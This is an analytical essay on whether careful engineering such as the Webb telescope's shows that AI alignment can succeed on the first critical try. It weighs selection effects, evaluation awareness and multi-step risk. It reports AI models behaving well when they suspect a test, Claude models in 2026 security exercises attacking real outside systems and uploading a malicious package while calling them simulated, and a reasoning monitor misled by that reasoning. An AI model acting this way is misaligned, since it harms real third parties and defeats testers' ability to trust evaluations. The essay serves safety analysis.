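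Suppose projects like Webb succeed either 80% or 20% of the time, and the two rates seem equally likely at first. If someone picks one project at random and finds that it succeeded, that result is four times as likely under the higher rate, so the probability of the higher rate rises from 50% to 80%.

If someone looks through several projects and mentions one because it succeeded, the listener learns only that at least one succeeded. Among *n* independent projects with success rate *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

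| Projects to choose from | Chance of at least one success at the 20% rate | Chance at the 80% rate | Evidence for the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 49% | 99% | 2 to 1 |
| 5 | 67% | over 99.9% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 20 | 99% | almost 100% | 1.01 to 1 |

Someone choosing from 20 projects will almost certainly find a success whichever success rate is true, so the example barely changes the odds. Only the weak form of the Webb reply is unaffected by this problem.

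The same arithmetic applies to Yudkowsky's examples. Even if such projects succeed 80% of the time, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 20 will fail, so someone who looks for a lost spacecraft will almost certainly find one.

Defenders of the Webb example can reply that nobody had to search for it afterwards, because the telescope was already famous before launch for the number of things that could go wrong, and engineers had counted its single-point failures. Pessimists would surely have cited it if it had failed. If people would have discussed Webb just as much either way, the choice of Webb as an example did not depend on the result, and the full 4 to 1 ratio applies again.

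The 4 to 1 ratio is probably too generous, because the people who use Webb to argue about AI already knew that it had worked. If there is an even chance that they would have discussed Webb whatever happened, and an even chance that they would instead have picked any success from 20 candidates, the ratio falls to about 1.5 to 1. Even at 4 to 1, a sceptic who gave the higher rate a 10% chance beforehand should raise that only to about 31%.

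Curiosity's landing could strengthen the case, since JPL had publicised it as "seven minutes of terror" weeks beforehand. Two independent successes, both chosen in advance, would favour the higher rate by 16 to 1. But the two are not fully independent, because both were expensive NASA missions with similar testing standards. People also recognised both as dangerous years ahead and spent heavily to make them safe. By contrast, NASA had conceived Mars Observer as a low-risk mission.

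## How testing an AI differs from testing a telescope

Webb's engineers tested a machine whose physics they understood, and they could list how their tests differed from conditions in space. When they found faults, they delayed the launch. The developers of a superintelligence may have none of these advantages, but they would have one that Webb's engineers lacked, because they can copy an AI model, run it thousands of times and retrain it when it misbehaves.

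### Knowing how the system works

The engineer in Yudkowsky's example who refuses to build a virus against ageing can't complete what *Irretrievability* calls "step zero", which is having a design that ought to work. Testing can't supply one. Yudkowsky argues that if NASA applied its methods to the virus, they would mostly show that it was unsafe and that nobody should release it. Similarly, a nuclear engineer would refuse to build a reactor that had only plain water to absorb neutrons. If good engineers turn down hopeless projects, then the record of space missions overstates what care alone can achieve.

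Yudkowsky puts superintelligence among the hopeless projects, at least with current methods. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a language model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they understand only a little of what those numbers do. Yudkowsky compares them to alchemists or, more charitably, to early metallurgists, who recorded which mixtures and temperatures made good alloys but knew nothing about crystal structure.

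Metallurgists made useful metal for centuries without understanding why their recipes worked, which suggests that people can rely on a recipe they don't understand as long as they use the product in much the same conditions as they tested it. Developers can also examine every number inside a model, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. One commenter on *Irretrievability* places much of their remaining hope in this work, because it could expose a dangerous model before the model does anything irreversible. Another replied that the company would see the warning and carry on, for fear of a rival catching up.

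### Listing the failures in advance

Engineers could count Webb's 344 single-point failures and write control plans for them, but an AI model has no comparable list of parts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models, relies instead on a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they are hiding, and that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Webb's design formula included a reserve for undiscovered properties, which had much the same purpose as the second claim but proved too small for cooling.

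The engineers' list of failures was also incomplete, since it did not include the cable snag that occurred in 2017. Even a complete list would not be enough if people failed to act on it. A commenter on *Irretrievability* writes that at least two people had calculated how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. The authorities thought the technical fix was too expensive, so they prohibited those conditions in the manuals. But the control room did not display the number that operators needed to follow the rule.

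### Matching the tests to real use

An AI is easier to test than a telescope in one respect. Engineers could not remove gravity when they tested the Webb telescope in a California factory, but developers can test a model on exactly the same text it would receive in use.

Developers cannot safely give an AI the power to kill everyone and see what it does, so they have to test it without that power. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between those tests and real use is much larger than the gap between a vacuum chamber and space, because physicists understood the conditions in space. Another commenter compares cautious progress in AI to worrying that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, then testing one with a tenth of the planned yield, then two tenths. Each safe test doesn't show whether the full-size bomb is safe unless there is some reason to think small explosions predict what the large one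 will do.

Kokotajlo adds two more differences. Companies often combine several changes in a new model after only basic tests of each one. A model's views may also change while it runs a whole research programme, because it will be exposed to far more ideas and arguments than in testing, many of them from other copies of itself. He compares this to running a car for a day in a workshop and then driving it for ten years through Texas dust and Canadian snow.

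These are reasons to make tests longer and more varied and to change fewer things at once, which developers could do if they had the time. A third difference, the AI's ability to recognise a test, is harder to deal with.

### Recognising a test

"Rockets and cars don't intelligently try to figure out whether they are in testing," Kokotajlo writes. Engineers can therefore send up a dummy with the mass of an astronaut and expect the capsule to work the same way. He asks readers to imagine space capsule software with a variable that is always 1 in tests and 0 when people are aboard. Many calculations depend on the variable, and nobody can read the code. No number of successful tests would show what the capsule does when the variable is 0.

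Current models often suspect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

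Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times, and in 960 of those runs it suspects it may be in a test and behaves well. In each of the other 40, it has a 1% chance of doing something dangerous. The chance that the testers see nothing wrong is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. If the model had never suspected a test, they would almost certainly have caught the fault, because the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

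The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it is, and even if it believes so, it may not act differently. The figure also covers only tests. If the model suspected a test just as often during ordinary work, its suspicion wouldn't help it distinguish tests from ordinary work.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. In its automated audits, an investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a second model scores how far that awareness shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, the level at which the tools connect awareness to a particular action. For three other recent Claude models, the figure was between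 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for awareness.

Developers could solve the problem without hiding their tests if they could train a model to behave the same way whether or not it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic encourages Claude to do this in its document on how Claude should behave. But to check that the training worked, developers would still need at least some tests that the model mistakes for real use.

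### Real systems that models called simulations

In 2026 Anthropic and AISI both reported cases in which models attacked real targets while describing them as simulated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents during security exercises in which Claude models were asked to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. In seven runs, each lasting between 10 and 34 hours, the models gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

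The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic reran the model from several points in the transcript, making the evidence stronger each time. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Copies that saw the same evidence without the rest of the transcript were much more likely to recognise that the surroundings were real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it carry on with the task.

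Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. An unreleased research model decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake. Its stopping may have been luck, because it carried on in most of the reruns.

Anthropic is cautious about these findings because models don't write down everything that affects their actions, and the evidence from interpretability was weak. In July, based on what the models had written about their surroundings, the company said that the incidents looked more like operational failures. It now thinks that evidence didn't justify such strong claims. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is usual in these exercises, so the incidents are a poor guide to everyday use.

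AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, in an exercise for which it had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI's researchers then studied the model in simulated versions of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other companies.

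Kokotajlo fears that an AI will recognise a test and behave well until it is over. In these incidents, models behaved badly while writing that they were in a simulation, so suspicion of a test doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is harder to interpret, and developers need good behaviour as evidence before they can trust a system with more power.

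### Freedom to delay

Webb's launch slipped by years, which cost a great deal of money but did not make the telescope more likely to fail. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies could not accept a similar delay. He thinks a company close to building superintelligence might manage a month of extra testing, but that a year would let its competitors overtake it. In several of the AI Futures Project's war games, AI systems told their company's chief executive that they could not reliably align the next generation and needed to slow down, and the chief executive overruled them. These were role-playing exercises run by people who already worried about a race, so they illustrate the pressure to keep going but don't measure how strong it would be.

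Governments could reduce the pressure by making every company slow down together. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to the pace of AI development. One commenter on *Irretrievability* objects that a worldwide ban would also have to work the first time, because a country might build hidden data centres while the more responsible companies paused. Even a partial slowdown would help with several of the differences above, since developers would have time to study each model before building the next.

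### The cost of failure

If Webb had failed, astronomers would have lost a telescope worth about $10 billion. NASA's reviewers put the chance of mission failure between 0.1% and 2%, and NASA accepted that risk. With about 8 billion people alive, the same chance of human extinction would mean 8 million to 160 million deaths on average. An AI project as safe as Webb would therefore still be extremely dangerous.

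So far, AI failures have been survivable. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports a serious incident that caused no real-world harm. AISI has since improved its security and monitoring. Optimists expect more such failures, and more chances to learn from them, before any system can take over.

They can also point out that an AI trying to take over would face a first critical try of its own. If people caught it, they might shut it down and become far more careful. A commenter who raised this asked why the odds should favour the AI. Others replied that a much more intelligent opponent could plan better and might get several attempts if people failed to notice the first ones. An AI could also ruin humanity by accident while its own plan failed, so its failure would not guarantee human success.

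### How much carries over

The optimists' case depends mainly on the fact that AI tests can be repeated. Webb's release devices could each fire only once, whereas Anthropic could rerun Mythos 5 from the middle of its attack many times, changing one piece of evidence at a time. Anthropic could also build new tests from what it learned. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a test it had kept out of the training.

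If each model differs only a little from the last, developers may be able to carry these lessons forward one step at a time. A commenter on *Irretrievability* cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who argues that nothing is truly unique and that people can usually learn something from similar cases. On this view, anyone who expects a future step to be completely unlike the earlier ones needs to explain why.

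Marks expects preparation to change the odds. This preparation includes alignment research, making society harder to attack, and getting weaker AIs to do useful research. He thinks its value will depend on how long people have with the weaker AIs, how well they use that time, and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that alignment must work on the first critical try, but expects researchers to learn a lot from earlier experiments and failures. He thinks the lack of retries is a bigger problem for institutions than for science, because nothing forces a company to solve alignment before it builds a more powerful system.

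The disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how much earlier work carries over to the first critical try, and both sides could be right that this work matters. If the chance of catastrophe without preparation were 90%, halving it would be enormously valuable but would still leave a 45% chance. Preparation would have to remove about 99% of the original risk to bring the chance below 1%.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle how much carries over from testing to real use. Anthropic had seen milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models, so the incidents were not a completely new kind of failure. But its pre-release tests didn't reveal how severe these problems could become, because none of them combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. The improvement in newer models is also hard to interpret. In follow-up tests, they took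 harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the tests. Only the first explanation gives much reason to expect the improvement to last in real use.

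### More than one critical try

Kokotajlo expects a series of critical tries, in which a well-aligned generation of AI could still produce a misaligned successor. He thinks the series will end once some generation finds an alignment method that works for all later ones, but the first AIs able to deceive their developers probably won't be able to find it quickly.

If try *i* has a chance *fᵢ* of failing, and the tries are independent, the chance of passing all *n* is (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *fₙ*). Kokotajlo's 44% chance of passing two tries is 2/3 × 2/3. One could object that people would learn from each success, so the risk should fall. The last column of the table is calculated with the risk halving each time.

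| Number of critical tries | Chance of passing all, if each has a 1/3 risk | Chance of passing all, if the risk halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 44% | 56% |
| 3 | 30% | 51% |
| 5 | 13% | 48% |

Learning makes a large difference over a long series. If the risk halves after each try, the chance that every try succeeds never falls below about 47%. But learning can't raise that chance above 67%, because the first try comes before any of these lessons. The work that Marks describes could do more, since it would reduce the risk of the first try too. However, the risk could rise between tries if AI capabilities grew faster than people's understanding of them.

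The tries may not be independent either. If they all depend on a single fact, such as whether a certain training method works on very capable systems, passing one makes passing the next more likely. In the extreme case they all succeed or fail together, and the chance of passing every one stays at 67% however many there are.

### Making the try less new or failure less final

Kokotajlo proposes realistic tests to make a critical try less new. He also proposes layers of monitoring and redundancy, which would make failures easier to recover from, and incentives for AIs to cooperate, such as payment.

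Evaluation awareness makes the first remedy harder, and the second has had mixed results. Anthropic found that its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. But another new monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated.

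Webb's engineers relied mainly on rehearsals on the ground, which made much of the deployment familiar by the time it happened in space. They also used backup circuits and pauses between steps where they could, but none of these measures could have saved the telescope if the sunshield had torn.
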